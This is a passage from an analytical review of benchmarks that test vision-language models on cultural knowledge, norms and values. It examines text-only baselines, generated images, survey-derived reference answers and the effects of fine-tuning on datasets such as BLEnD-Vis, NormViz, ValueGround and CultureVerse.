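Weak distractors may also contribute to the high scores. If three of the options don't fit the photograph, a model can choose the fourth without reading the question. Kołos and colleagues tried to prevent this by reviewing every item that models solved more than about 60% of the time without the question. They replaced distractors, added options such as "none of the above", or made the question open-ended. The best model's 56% comes from the edited version, so datasets without this check may be even easier to solve from the options.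 This may partly explain why scores on CVQA and Afri-MCQA fell so far when the options were removed.

### Changing the language and the time to reason

Kołos and colleagues also kept the pictures but had a model translate 465 of the questions into English and German, then corrected the translations by hand. Qwen3.5-397B lost about seven points in both languages. The much smaller Qwen3.5-9B gained eight points in English and six in German, so some of its errors in Polish must have come from misunderstanding the question rather than from misreading the picture or lacking facts.

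The larger model's drop is harder to explain. The sample has 15 questions from each of 31 subject groups, and eight of them are about the Polish language, including idioms, grammar and spelling. A question about a Polish idiom may make little sense in English. Models also had to give open-ended answers in Polish whatever the language of the question. So the drop doesn't necessarily mean that Qwen3.5-397B understands Polish better than English.

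The open-ended answers also had to be spelled correctly. "Powstanie Warszawskie", the Warsaw Uprising, counts as wrong because standard Polish writes it in lower case. This strictness probably had little effect on the results. DeepSeek-V4-Pro sorted all the models' answers by type of error and labelled only 3% as misspelled, compared with 49% that gave a wrong fact or name and 20% that broke the format instructions.

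Qwen3.5-397B scored 58.3% on the full test without its reasoning mode, 13 points less than with it. Reasoning raised its score on history and society from 60% to 80%, but on plain image understanding only from 82% to 87%. As in BanglaVerse, at least some of the errors without reasoning were evidently not due to missing knowledge. Reasoning may also have made the model's choices more stable when the options rotated. Ministral-3-14B, however, scored four points lower with reasoning.

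### Replacing the picture with hints

Removing the picture takes away the place, the objects and every visual detail at once. To see how much each matters, Awal and colleagues tested GPT-4 on CulturalVQA in 2024, giving it the question alone, the question with the country, the question with the names of things Google Lens had found in the picture, or the question with the picture.

Sample questions from the dataset suggest how the wording alone, or the name of the country, could help a model answer. One question is about the instrument a woman is using to prepare Ethiopian coffee. A model that knows about Ethiopian coffee can answer "jebena" from the wording alone. Another is about the famous event where people often serve the dish in the picture. The wording gives no clue to the event, but Oktoberfest is a good guess for a model that is told the country is Germany.

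A third question asks which Turkish city a group of performers comes from. Knowing the country isn't enough to answer it, but if Google Lens identified the performers as whirling dervishes, a model could work out that the answer is Konya. None of these hints would help much with the question about the Turkish tea glass discussed earlier, because that answer depends on the shape of the glass.

Giving GPT-4 the object names raised its score, but the score stayed far below the one with the image. Brazil was an exception. Telling GPT-4 the country also helped, but less. Awal and colleagues conclude that the questions need a good deal of visual understanding, and the results support this for most countries.

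The country and the object names were added to the question separately, though, so we can't sum their effects to break down the score. Google Lens can also mislabel a dish or leave out the object that matters. When GPT-4 did better with the picture than with the object names, the reason could be a detail that no name conveys or a mistake by Google Lens.

Google Lens may supply the answer outright. One question asks what the art in a picture is called, and if Lens labels it "rangoli", GPT-4 only has to repeat the word. Adding the object names therefore tests Lens and GPT-4 together, while comparing the question alone with the question plus the country tests only GPT-4.

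### One fact in three forms

A text-only baseline leaves the model without the subject of the question. A stricter comparison would name the subject in one version and show it in the other. Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *BLEnD-Vis*, did this with facts about everyday life in 16 countries and regions. They started from BLEnD, a text dataset that people from those places had helped create, and used GPT-4o to select questions whose answers a picture could show. That left 313 question templates. Each fact appears in three four-option forms, all in English. For a fact about spicy potatoes in Spain, they would look roughly like this:

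- **Original:** The question names Spain and asks for the food, with four foods as options.
- **Reworded:** The question names spicy potatoes and asks for the region, with four regions as options.
- **Image:** The question is the same as the reworded one, but a picture and the words "this food" replace the name.

Each form has 21,782 questions. Twelve models from 2024 and 2025 averaged 54.0% on the original form, 52.0% on the reworded form and 69.8% on the image form. On the reworded form, GPT-4o lost six points and Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost nine, while three of the weaker models improved. Tan and colleagues interpret the two-point average drop as a sign that models rely on superficial patterns. But the rewording reverses the question and replaces all the options, so the reworded form may simply be a different test.

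The average drop is small, but there are also large differences between regions. The table gives the average scores of the 12 models for eight of the 16 regions. The last column gives the minimum share of facts that the models got right in only one of the two forms, reworded or image. That share is at least the difference between the two scores.

| Region | Original | Reworded | Image | Right in only one of the last two forms |
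|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 64.9% | 77.4% | 80.9% | At least 3% |
| China | 61.9% | 67.8% | 82.2% | At least 14% |
| South Korea | 58.6% | 67.0% | 78.2% | At least 11% |
| Greece | 54.4% | 48.4% | 74.6% | At least 26% |
| West Java | 44.2% | 44.3% | 59.3% | At least 15% |
| Ethiopia | 43.8% | 37.5% | 64.7% | At least 27% |
| Algeria | 50.7% | 36.8% | 53.3% | At least 17% |
| North Korea | 49.5% | 35.5% | 55.5% | At least 20% |

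Rewording raised the score for the United States by 12 points and lowered it for Algeria and North Korea by 14. The gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 16 regions grew from 22 points to 42, although the underlying facts were the same. Tan and colleagues suggest that a model that can't identify where something comes from chooses a well-known country, which would raise scores on American questions and lower them on Algerian ones. If so, much of the wider gap comes from how models guess.

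The choice of regions may also have lowered some scores. West Java is part of Indonesia, but the dataset lists them as separate regions. The team removed questions where a distractor could also be correct, but if any remaining questions offered both West Java and Indonesia as options, a model could lose points for placing a West Javanese dish in Indonesia.

### What the generated pictures add

Models scored 18 points higher on average on the image form than on the reworded form, but the pictures may have contained clues to the answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image generated all 4,916 pictures from prompts that included the region, which is what the question asks for. A picture of potatoes "in Spain" might include Spanish tiles or a flag, so a model could answer correctly without recognising the dish. The gap therefore doesn't show that the models knew more about the pictures than about the names.

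To compare generated pictures with real ones, Tan and colleagues had people find photographs online for 100 of the facts. Three models averaged 76.3% on the photographs and 74.7% on the generated pictures, so the generated pictures were evidently no easier. But a photograph of a dish in Spain can have a revealing background too, so the check doesn't show that the models recognised the food. The average was only 55.0% on pictures from an older version of the generator, which suggests that results from datasets with older synthetic images may underestimate what models can recognise.

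Three annotators also examined 500 of the pictures, and at least two of the three judged 5.4% of the pictures to be poor representations of their subject. The annotators could look up unfamiliar things online, but that is less reliable than asking someone from Assam or Algeria whether the picture looks right.

On average, the models were right in both the reworded and the image form for 42.19% of the facts. Subtracting this share from each score gives the share for which they were right in only one:

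right in only one form = (52.03 − 42.19) + (69.82 − 42.19) = 37.47%

This total consists of about 28% that the models got right only with the picture and 10% that they got right only with the name. The 10% are the clearest cases of a visual problem, since the model could match the name, but not the picture, to the region. Some of them will be due to poor pictures or lucky guesses. Luck matters a good deal here, because a model that guessed at random in both forms would be right in exactly one of them 37.5% of the time.

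A training experiment suggests that models can also answer wrongly because they mishandle the form of the question. Tan and colleagues trained four models on reworded text questions from 250 templates, then tested them on image questions from the other 63. PaliGemma2-10B's score rose from 52.7% to 92.6%. The training contained no pictures, so it can't have taught the model to interpret images. The model probably already had most of the ability it needed. The average score for all four models rose by 16 points, while training on image questions raised their text scores by only four.

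### Plausible statements that the picture does not support

A model may also choose the right answer because it matches a stereotype of the region. In *Once Correct, Still Wrong*, Mousi, Dalvi and colleagues (2026) designed a test for this with images from 17 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. Their dataset, M²CQA, has 9,990 items, each with an image, one true statement about it and two false ones that would be plausible in the region. One image shows a khanjar, a traditional dagger. One false statement describes it as a ceremonial sword for traditional dances, and the other as a hunting knife for outdoor survival.

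GPT-4.1 wrote a multiple-choice question about each image. The team then gave the questions to GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash without the images and discarded any that both answered correctly. GPT-4.1 turned the options of the remaining questions into separate statements, and the tested models judged each one true or false. The statements are in English, Modern Standard Arabic, and the Egyptian and Levantine dialects.

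The main measure, the counterfactual hallucination rate, covers only items for which the model accepted the true statement:

counterfactual hallucination rate = (items with the true statement right − items with all three right) / items with the true statement right

In Modern Standard Arabic, Gemma-3 (27B) accepted 93% of the true statements and had a rate of 30%, so it judged all three statements correctly for about 65% of the images. The table shows results for models that answered directly, without giving reasons. The dialect figures are averages of Egyptian and Levantine. Fanar-Oryx and AIN are Arabic-focused models.

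| Model | English: true accepted | English: rate | Standard Arabic: true accepted | Standard Arabic: rate | Dialects: true accepted | Dialects: rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL (32B) | 93% | 10% | 88% | 14% | 88% | 17% |
| Gemma-3 (27B) | 94% | 19% | 93% | 30% | 93% | 32% |
| Fanar-Oryx | 94% | 12% | 74% | 14% | 71% | 15% |
| AIN | 93% | 14% | 95% | 55% | 97% | 79% |

The pictures were the same in every language, so weak vision can't explain why the rates rose in Arabic. Mousi and colleagues suggest that models rely on regional associations when they are less certain of the language. A tendency to answer "true" regardless of the statement would explain AIN's results better. In the dialects, AIN accepted 97% of the true statements but also 62% of the false ones. A model that guessed at random would accept at least one of the two false statements 75% of the time, and AIN did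 so 79% of the time.

Absurd false statements would help test this. If AIN also accepted the statement that the khanjar was a teapot, its high rate would have little to do with cultural associations. Fanar-Oryx shows the opposite tendency. Its rate stayed low in Arabic, but it rejected more than a quarter of the true statements.

Translation could also be partly responsible, because all the Arabic versions were machine-translated. The original English statements aren't fully reliable either. When people checked 15% of the dataset, two annotators agreed only 78% of the time on whether a picture supported a statement, and a third settled the rest. A few bad items can't explain differences as large as AIN's, but disputed items could account for most of a 10% rate in English.

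The order of reasoning and answering also mattered. When AIN had to answer first and then justify itself, its rate in the dialects fell from 79% to 43%. According to the abstract, reasoning before answering "consistently increases" the rate, but it lowered Gemma-3's rate in all three language groups, from 30% to 23% in Standard Arabic. Gemma-3's result is closer to that of Qwen3.5-397B on PoVisLE.

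One example in the paper shows how a flawed statement can penalise careful reasoning. The statement is that star anise is common in Middle Eastern cooking and is visible in a dish of chicken biryani. Qwen3-VL accepted it when it answered before reasoning. When it reasoned first, it identified the star anise but rejected the statement because the spice is more typical of South and East Asian cooking. Mousi and colleagues count this as an error, but the statement combines two claims, and the model gave a reason to doubt the one about Middle Eastern cooking.

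### Seeing, knowing and reading

Problems with language are the easiest to isolate because translating the question changes neither the picture nor the fact. Qwen3.5-9B's eight-point gain in English is good evidence of such a problem, since people had corrected the translations. The rise in M²CQA's rates is weaker evidence because nobody wrote the Arabic statements by hand.

PoVisLE's text-only baseline shows that models use the picture, but not whether their remaining errors come from misreading it or from lacking the relevant knowledge. The models' high scores on plain image understanding suggest that a general inability to see isn't the main problem, although there are only 118 of those questions and they differ from the cultural ones.

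Asking about a thing first by name and then by picture can locate a model's failure more precisely, as long as the picture doesn't reveal the answer in some other way. BLEnD-Vis doesn't meet this condition because its pictures may show the region, so its pairs are more informative when a model answers correctly from the name but wrongly from the picture than when it does the reverse. The next section covers similar comparisons for social norms.

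None of these designs can prove that a model lacks a fact. The models in BLEnD-Vis were wrong in both the reworded and the image form for 20% of the facts. Missing knowledge is the natural explanation, but the same models might answer some of these questions correctly after training on the format or with time to reason. Other questions may have a wrong answer key. To rule out wrong keys, people from the region would have to answer the same questions, ideally in both forms.

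## Tests of norms and values in pictures

People within one country can disagree about whether a gift is rude or whether having children is a duty. Nobody can correct these opinions the way people from a region can correct a CVQA annotator's wrong name for a dish, so a test of norms or values can at best use the answer that most members of some group would give. The choice of group affects the score, because a model's answer may match one group's judgement and not another's.

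Three projects from 2026 compared models' answers with different sources. NormViz (Yerukola and colleagues) used the majority judgement of three annotators from the relevant country. *ValueGround* (Wang, Leiter and colleagues) used average answers to the World Values Survey. *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models* (Howard, Su and Fraser) asked models about the values of a person in a picture and compared the answers with what similar groups of people report in surveys.

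### Turning a norm into two images

NormViz starts from 7,463 written norms for 16 countries, taken from three text benchmarks. Many of these norms can't be shown in a picture, such as "Remain humble" or a rule about which family gives a wedding gift. GPT-4o scored each norm from 0 to 10 for how easily a viewer could see it, and the team kept those that scored at least 7.

GPT-4o also classified each norm as something to follow or to avoid. It then described one scene that shows the behaviour and a similar scene, called "benign", in which nothing has special meaning. In a Japanese example, a guest gives a plate decorated with four koi, which is offensive because the word for "four" sounds like the word for "death". In the benign scene, the plate has three koi.

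The team obtained the images in three ways:

- **Generated (65.2% of pairs):** Imagen 3.0 made each image separately from its description.
- **Edited (27.6%):** Gemini 2.0 Flash changed one detail of a generated image, such as the colour of an envelope.
- **Retrieved (7.2%):** The team searched for matching photographs on websites with the country's domain, such as ".in" for India.

Three annotators then labelled both images in each pair as appropriate, inappropriate or benign. The team kept a pair only if at least two of the three agreed on each label and the two labels differed. The annotators also had to confirm that the images matched their descriptions and showed the same norm. Of 8,456 pairs, 3,272 passed.

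Agreement between two of three annotators is a fairly weak requirement, since three people choosing at random among three labels would produce a majority 78% of the time. To qualify, annotators also had to label at least four of five trial pairs the way the researchers had, and for some countries the team recruited by ethnicity as well. People who disagreed with the researchers about the trial pairs, or who belonged to other ethnic groups, therefore had less influence on what counts as proper.

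### Group accuracy

A model sees one image at a time, along with the name of the country, and decides whether the behaviour is culturally meaningful, inappropriate or neutral. These options correspond to norms to follow, norms to avoid and benign scenes. The main score counts pairs instead of single images:

group accuracy = pairs with both images classified correctly / all pairs

A model that gives the same answer every time scores 0%, because the two images in a pair never share a label. PaliGemma 2 scored 0%, and its results for each label are consistent with always answering "meaningful". Random guessing among the three options gives about 11%. Guessing only between "meaningful" and "neutral" gives 16%, since 64% of the pairs have those two labels.

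Gemini 3 Flash scored highest of the 21 models, at 25.3%. The table shows six of the models and includes two further conditions, in which Yerukola and colleagues either added a written description of the scene to the image or replaced the image with the description.

| Model | Image | Image and description | Description only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25.3% | 32.7% | 40.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL (7B) | 23.0% | 30.8% | 32.7% |
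| GPT-5.2 | 22.7% | 37.8% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3-VL (8B) | 19.6% | 28.1% | 40.2% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 (1B) | 13.8% | 19.7% | 2.7% |
| Molmo 2 (8B) | 5.0% | 22.4% | 30.1% |

Most models were worst at recognising inappropriate behaviour. Gemini 3 Flash had an F1 score of 54 out of 100, GPT-5.2 scored 18 and Qwen2.5-VL scored 14. The F1 score combines how many of the inappropriate images a model finds with how often it is right when it labels an image inappropriate.

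A preference for pleasant answers could be partly responsible. *Are Vision Language Models Cross-Cultural Theory of Mind Reasoners?* describes a test with questions about emotions, intentions and breaches of norms. The best of the newer models reached 94% accuracy, but the paper cautions that models may have scored well by choosing positive descriptions over negative distractors. This preference would lower a model's score on NormViz whenever the right answer is that a gift is offensive.

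Yerukola and colleagues report that models do worse on countries in the Global South, but their results are more mixed. Seventeen of the 21 models scored below their own overall average on Kenya and India, and 15 did on the United States, although it has only 92 pairs. Between three and six did on Brazil, Argentina, Egypt and France. As with CVQA, some countries' sets may simply be harder.

### When a description replaces the picture

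Molmo 2's group accuracy rose from 5.0% to 30.1% when Yerukola and colleagues replaced each image with the description they had used to generate or find it, such as "A pair of chopsticks standing upright in a bowl of rice". These descriptions include the detail that matters and leave out most of the rest. The researchers take this as a sign that Molmo 2 is especially poor at connecting what is in an image with what it can handle in words.

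With the image, Molmo 2's F1 score for benign scenes was only 6, so it seems to have almost never answered "neutral" correctly. Since 85% of the pairs include a benign scene, it could get very few pairs right. With the description alone, that F1 score rose to 55. Much of the improvement may therefore come from answering "neutral" more often, and we can't tell how much comes from the description supplying a detail the model had missed in the image.

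Even with the description, Molmo 2 got 70% of the pairs wrong, and GPT-5.2, the best model in this condition, got 55% wrong. Yerukola and colleagues conclude that models have more trouble judging behaviour by local norms than seeing it. This is plausible, but they don't report how well new annotators from each country would do on the finished test. The difference between "meaningful" and "neutral" is small, and local people might often disagree about it. The annotators also labelled the images rather than the descriptions, which may leave out details.

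Yerukola and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen3-VL on generated images with explanations of norms that don't appear in the test. The smaller model's group accuracy rose from 14.9% to 27.7%. In a reduced version of the experiment, the smaller model scored 23.2% after this kind of training and 23.9% after training on the test's own norms. The larger model scored 24.5% and 26.7%, respectively. If the main problem were that the models didn't know these norms, one would expect a bigger difference, though brief training may also be a poor way to teach facts.

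### Survey answers as pictures

For ValueGround, Wang and colleagues selected 224 questions about attitudes from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey and reduced each to its two most opposed answers. They then calculated the mean response in each of 13 countries and chose the nearer of the two:

reference answer = A if |mean − code of A| < |mean − code of B|, and B if the reverse holds

On a scale from 1 to 10, countries with means of 5.6 and 9 get the same reference answer. That answer may also differ from the majority view. If 60% of people answer 5 and 40% answer 10, the mean is 7, so the reference answer is 10 although most people answered below the midpoint.

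A language model first planned a scene that suited both answers. An image generator drew a neutral version of the scene, usually as a comic, and an editing model changed it once for each answer. Another model checked the results and sent faulty pairs back. For a question about how much control people have over their lives, one picture shows a person steering a boat through waves, and the other shows someone turning a useless wheel on a stranded boat.

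Wang and colleagues used the same pairs for all 13 countries. They checked the pictures themselves, and the four people who helped test their automatic judge came from China and Germany. They didn't recruit people in Kenya or Mexico to find out whether viewers there see the same contrast in the pictures.

The model receives the country, the question and the two pictures, and chooses the picture that better matches the country's "typical value orientation". It is instructed to ignore ethnicity, clothing, language, architecture and scenery. Wang and colleagues give no reason for this rule, but their design needs something like it because the same drawing is used for both Nigeria and Japan, and the people and houses in it have to look like they come from somewhere. Without the rule, a model asked about Nigeria might choose the picture that looks more Nigerian instead of comparing what the people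 are doing.

CVQA's questions often depend on the details that this prompt excludes. The instruction to ignore those details may not work. Researchers could test it by redrawing the same scene with different-looking people and seeing whether the model's answers change.

### The same choice in words and in pictures

Wang and colleagues also gave the models the two answers in words instead of pictures. Unlike text-only baselines on factual questions, which remove the picture, this version still gives the model both answers to choose from. Random guessing is right 50% of the time in either version.

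In a third task, the models had to match each picture to its written answer, with no country involved. They were right 86.5% of the time on average. The last two columns of the table cover only the questions that the model matched correctly.

| Model | Words | Pictures | Words, matched only | Pictures, matched only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0% | 70.2% | 79.9% | 74.9% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 72.2% | 66.6% | 72.2% | 70.2% |
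| Qwen3-VL (32B) | 72.7% | 62.3% | 72.7% | 63.6% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 (24B) | 72.8% | 59.9% | 72.3% | 61.1% |
| Gemma-3 (27B) | 68.5% | 59.8% | 68.6% | 60.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.9% | 56.7% | 69.9% | 59.3% |
| Average | 72.8% | 62.6% | 72.6% | 64.9% |

With pictures, the models lost about 45% of their above-chance score. All six models scored lower with pictures in all 13 countries. The paper's appendix gives the average drop as 12.0 points instead of 10.2, without explaining the difference.

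Average picture scores ranged from 58% for Mexico to 69% for the United States. Countries with low picture scores mostly had low text scores too, and the two scores had a correlation of 0.79 across models and countries. Much of the difference between countries therefore appears even without pictures.

On the questions that the models matched correctly, they scored 7.7 points lower with pictures. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models have trouble applying what they know about a country to a picture, even when they can tell which answer it shows. Lucky guesses weaken this conclusion somewhat, because guessing produces a correct match half the time. If the models recognised 73% of the pairs and guessed the rest, about 16% of their correct matches were luck. Scoring at chance on the questions they matched by luck would alone lower their score by about 3.5 points, nearly half the gap. For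 GPT-5.4 mini, the gap was only about two points.

Turning an opinion into a picture can also change the question. One question asks whether problems are almost certain if a woman earns more than her husband. Gemma-3 chose "disagree" when asked about Brazil in words, but when given the pictures, it chose a visibly tense couple over a contented one. The written answers are opinions about a claim, while the pictures show the situation. A model could reasonably take the contented couple to represent what Brazilians want and the tense couple what often happens.

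Between 22% and 39% of a model's answers changed when pictures replaced the words. Changes were slightly more common when a country's survey average was close to the midpoint. In the fifth of the data closest to the midpoint, 33% of answers changed, compared with 28% to 31% in the rest, so closeness to the midpoint explains only a little of the instability.

### The values of a person in a church or a mosque

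Howard and colleagues asked models to judge an individual shown in a set of about 59,800 images. The images place the same person in different settings, including six kinds of religious building, eight countries, and homes at three income levels. The homes come from Dollar Street, the collection that DeVries and colleagues used to test object recognition. For the religious settings, one prompt asks what moral values the person holds "based on the depicted religious context". Others ask about ethical and political values.

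Qwen2.5-VL listed values related to care most often for people in a church. It listed loyalty and sanctity relatively often for people in a Hindu temple or Shinto shrine. With Qwen3.6-27B, ethical values that suggest warmth became less common as the home became richer, falling from 0.71 to 0.43, while those that suggest competence rose from 0.24 to 0.31. The person was the same in each set of pictures, so the setting is the likely cause. For LLaVA-v1.6 and Molmo, however, almost all the variation between settings was no greater than the variation between answers when the team repeated the question for the same setting.

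None of these lists can be right or wrong, since the person in the mosque could be a believer, an electrician or a tourist. Howard and colleagues therefore tested whether the lists differ between settings in ways that resemble how survey answers differ between groups of people. They used GPT-5.4 to sort the listed values into the categories of Moral Foundations Theory, which divides morality into a few basic concerns. They compared only loyalty, authority and sanctity, because their scores from the World Values Survey didn't agree with a dedicated moral questionnaire on the other categories.

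For each concern, they ranked the settings by the models' answers and by the survey, then calculated the correlation between the rankings:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here *d* is the difference between a setting's two ranks and *n* is the number of settings. A value of 1 means the two rankings are in the same order, −1 means they are in reverse order, and 0 means they have no overall relationship.

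Among the six main models, Qwen2.5-VL's rankings of religions had the highest average correlation with the survey's, at 0.41. The correlation fell to 0.04 when Howard and colleagues replaced the image of a religious building with text naming the setting, such as "a person in a Christian church". They conclude that the models' judgements about religion depend strongly on the image.

The results are too uncertain to support much more than that. The survey has no separate category for Shinto, which leaves only five religions to rank, so swapping two adjacent religions in a perfect ranking lowers the correlation by 0.1. The 95% intervals for Qwen2.5-VL's image results include zero for all three concerns. Removing the image removes the person as well as the building, so the building may not account for the whole change.

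For nationality, naming the country sometimes gave better agreement than showing it in a picture, perhaps because a country's name is clearer than a street scene. Models also did better with words than with pictures in ValueGround, but there the pictures replaced the answers, and the prompt always named the country.

The income results are more consistent. In the World Values Survey, people with lower incomes endorse authority more, but all six models attributed it more to people in richer homes, with correlations from −0.33 to −0.83. The reversal weakened on average when the team named the income level instead of showing the home, and it disappeared for Molmo. Different definitions of authority may explain part of the reversal. The survey items cover topics such as confidence in the army and the police, while the models' lists included values such as order and hierarchy, which could also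 describe a wealthy household.

The person's appearance also affected the results. For people who looked Middle Eastern, Qwen3.6-27B put two income levels in the same order as the survey in only 11% of comparisons, against 48% to 67% for the other groups. Three other models also scored below the chance level of 50% for this group. Howard and colleagues suggest that these models attribute faith, family and deference to people who look Middle Eastern regardless of the home shown. They found no sign that this group's images were of poorer quality. A flaw in the survey ranking can't easily explain the difference either, because the ranking was the same for every group.

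### Is a typical value a stereotype?

A test that rewards a model for applying a country's typical values may reward stereotyping, because those values are generalisations about millions of people. Wang and colleagues say that their reference answers are rough survey tendencies, not fixed properties of a population, and that nobody should use the test to rank cultures or profile people. They acknowledge that drawing a value as a scene can oversimplify it and that their checks only reduce this risk. Yerukola and colleagues note that norms vary within a country and call for tests based on other groupings.

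Howard and colleagues use the surveys to diagnose how models treat groups. They warn that a model could reproduce a survey's ranking perfectly and still be wrong to apply it to an individual, and they think refusing to answer may be better. Gemma-4-31B refused more than 90% of the time, and they analysed it separately instead of giving it a low score.

These replies work better for questions about countries than for questions about individuals. Once "typical" is defined, someone can answer "Which answer is more typical in Japan?" without assuming that any particular Japanese person agrees. No survey, however, can establish what the person in the mosque believes.

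Even when the benchmarks treat countries as the unit, their scoring could better account for disagreement within each country. ValueGround could have models estimate what share of a country's people agree with a statement, and so give credit for knowing that opinion is divided. NormViz could keep the pairs its annotators disagreed on and test whether models recognise them as disputed.

### The model's own values

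The questions in these tests are about what people in a country consider proper, what answer is typical there, or what someone in a picture believes, not about the model's own values. A correct answer doesn't show that the model shares a norm, since even a person who rejects a norm can know that most of their neighbours accept it. A wrong answer may come from misreading the picture or from a lack of information about the country, so it doesn't show that the model holds the opposite value.

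The results are better evidence of the associations models have learned, such as the one between wealth and authority. Even these associations can change with the format, so a claim about what a model associates with Brazilians, for example, needs support from more than one kind of prompt. To learn about a model's own values, researchers would have to look at what it recommends or refuses when nobody asks it to speak for a particular group. Gemma-4-31B's refusals come closest to such evidence, but they may follow from a rule its developer trained it to apply.

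## Machine-assembled datasets and what training on them changes

Locally written datasets like CVQA and CulturalVQA are too small to train a model on. To get more data, researchers collect subjects and pictures from Wikipedia, Wikidata and image search, and use language models to write the questions.

Training on such data also works as an experiment. If a model does badly on questions about Ethiopia and improves after training on Ethiopian material, the lack of that material was probably part of the cause. But training also teaches a model what the questions look like and how to answer them. To separate these effects, researchers would have to compare local material with similar material from somewhere else:

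effect of local content = score after training on local data − score after training on the same amount of data from elsewhere

None of the studies discussed here makes exactly this comparison for a cultural benchmark, but some come close.

### CultureVerse: from Wikipedia pages to questions

Liu and colleagues released CultureVerse in January 2025. It covers 15 categories of things that a photograph can show, such as food, festivals, landmarks and historical figures. They built it in five steps:

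1. GPT-4o went through Wikipedia pages for each country and listed up to ten of the most famous cultural elements on each page.
2. The team merged duplicates and kept only names that appeared at least twice in a country's pages.
3. GPT-4o removed names that were too abstract, like "Imperial Cuisine", or too general, like "steak".
4. The team took five pictures of each remaining concept from Google Images, one for testing and four for training.
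5. GPT-4o wrote up to three kinds of multiple-choice question about each concept.

The dataset has 19,682 concepts from 188 countries and regions, and 228,053 questions. The test set covers the better-known concepts, which make up a little over half of all the concepts.

For Pha That Luang, a Buddhist monument in Laos, the recognition question asks which famous structure is in the picture. The knowledge question doesn't name the monument and asks which ruler was in power when it was rebuilt. The scene question asks what a visitor would most likely see at a festival there. The answer is a parade with traditional music and dance, and the distractors are a ceremony for ancient Hindu deities, a cooking contest and fireworks for the lunar new year. Someone who knows nothing about Laos could easily choose the parade.

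The scene question about Peking Opera is even easier. It asks what a character's face paint and costume might symbolise, and the distractors include the weather in the story and the importance of technology. All 16 models in the 2024 test did best on scene questions, and GPT-4o scored 96% on them. Liu and colleagues think the added context helped the models connect what they saw with its meaning. Weak distractors are at least as likely to explain the high scores. GPT-4o may also have had an advantage because it wrote the questions.

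Ten people checked the test set, using search engines as well as their own knowledge. Two judged each item and another verified the result. They found that 98% of the concepts matched their country and that 93% of the scene questions had a correct answer. But ten people can't know 188 countries at first hand, so although they could look up a date for Pha That Luang, they couldn't judge whether people in Laos would find it worth asking about.

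They also checked whether questions were correct and related to the concept, a weaker standard than requiring the picture to answer them. *GIMMICK* (2025) describes a stricter procedure. Its team generated 17,369 question-and-answer pairs and cut them to 9,900 with automatic rules, such as removing questions with words like "maybe". Then 18 trained experts from six world regions reviewed the remaining pairs, with instructions that each question must require both cultural knowledge and the image.

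GPT-4o's instructions for choosing concepts narrow the subject further, because each concept had to be unique to a country, very famous there and uncommon elsewhere. A soup that families in three neighbouring countries eat every week would probably be excluded, although it may matter more in daily life than a national monument.

### CulturalGround: from database entries to questions

CulturalGround, the dataset in *Grounding Multilingual Multimodal LLMs With Cultural Knowledge*, is about a hundred times larger. It draws on Wikidata, a public database of structured facts about people, places and things. A Carnegie Mellon University team selected about three million entries linked to 42 countries by properties such as place of birth or heritage status, and downloaded up to three pictures of each from Wikimedia.

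A template turned each fact into a question, such as "Where was this person born?" Two language models, Qwen2.5-72B and Gemma-3-27B, then reworded the questions to sound more natural without naming the person or thing. This produced 22 million questions in 39 languages.

The method covers subjects that CultureVerse would miss, because many of the entries don't have a Wikipedia page. But the database reflects what its contributors record. Temples and villages are prominent among the Indian entries, railway stations and provinces among the Chinese, and shrines, schools and universities among the Japanese. A question about which province a station is in has a clear answer, but few residents would choose it to represent their culture. The team acknowledges that richer countries have more entries and images, and that the data contains little about social norms, dialects or unspoken values.

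Other models then checked whether each picture matched its question. They were instructed to accept an item whenever they were unsure, since they might not recognise obscure subjects. The check is therefore weakest for the subjects the team most wanted to add. The number of questions that passed is also unclear, because the process diagram gives 14 million after filtering, while the text describes all 22 million as high-quality.

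### The same concepts in training and in the test

Liu and colleagues trained four models on CultureVerse and called the resulting models CultureVLM. The table shows the models' test set scores before and after training.

| Model | Recognition | Knowledge | Scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | 51.2% → 88.0% | 48.1% → 90.9% | 72.4% → 95.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | 53.1% → 89.7% | 38.5% → 92.2% | 61.4% → 96.1% |
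| Phi-3-Vision (4B) | 54.9% → 87.5% | 56.4% → 90.8% | 79.1% → 95.8% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision (11B) | 71.9% → 89.1% | 73.7% → 91.5% | 87.9% → 96.2% |

The gap between regions almost disappeared after training. The smaller LLaVA had scored 63% on questions about the Americas and 54% on questions about Asia, and it scored 92% on both afterwards.

This is weaker evidence that missing data caused the gap than it looks, because the training set includes every concept in the test set. Only the photographs differ, and GPT-4o generated both sets of questions. A model trained on four labelled pictures of Pha That Luang should recognise a fifth. The result shows that the model can learn the concepts it is trained on, but not that it would do better on the many Lao subjects that CultureVerse leaves out.

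Much of the improvement may not have come from learning about the concepts. Liu and colleagues found that scores fell only slightly even when they cut the training data to 5%, which is fewer than 10,000 questions and can cover at most half of the concepts. Results from the two LLaVA models also suggest this. On knowledge questions, the larger model scored ten points below the smaller one before training and slightly above it afterwards. A larger version of the same model is unlikely to contain fewer facts, so its low initial score probably came from trouble with the prompt, which asked for step-by-step reasoning.

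Liu and colleagues also trained the smaller LLaVA on data from one continent at a time, which is the closest any of these studies comes to leaving countries out. The table shows how these models did on questions about Africa.

| Trained on | Recognition | Knowledge | Scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 85.8% | 86.8% | 93.6% |
| Europe | 77.6% | 80.5% | 92.7% |
| Asia | 75.8% | 81.3% | 94.4% |
| Americas | 75.4% | 79.3% | 93.4% |
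| Oceania | 64.1% | 73.2% | 86.6% |

Training on African data helped most with recognition questions, where the model scored 8 to 22 points higher than models trained on data from other continents. On scene questions, the model trained on Asian data did better than the one trained on African data, so those questions evidently require little knowledge of Africa.

Training on data from Oceania alone raised the score on knowledge questions about all regions from 48% to 74%, well over half of the improvement from the full dataset. Pictures from Oceania can't have taught the model much about Italian architects or Lao kings, so most of that gain must come from learning how to handle the questions. On recognition, training on Oceania alone produced only about a third of the full improvement.

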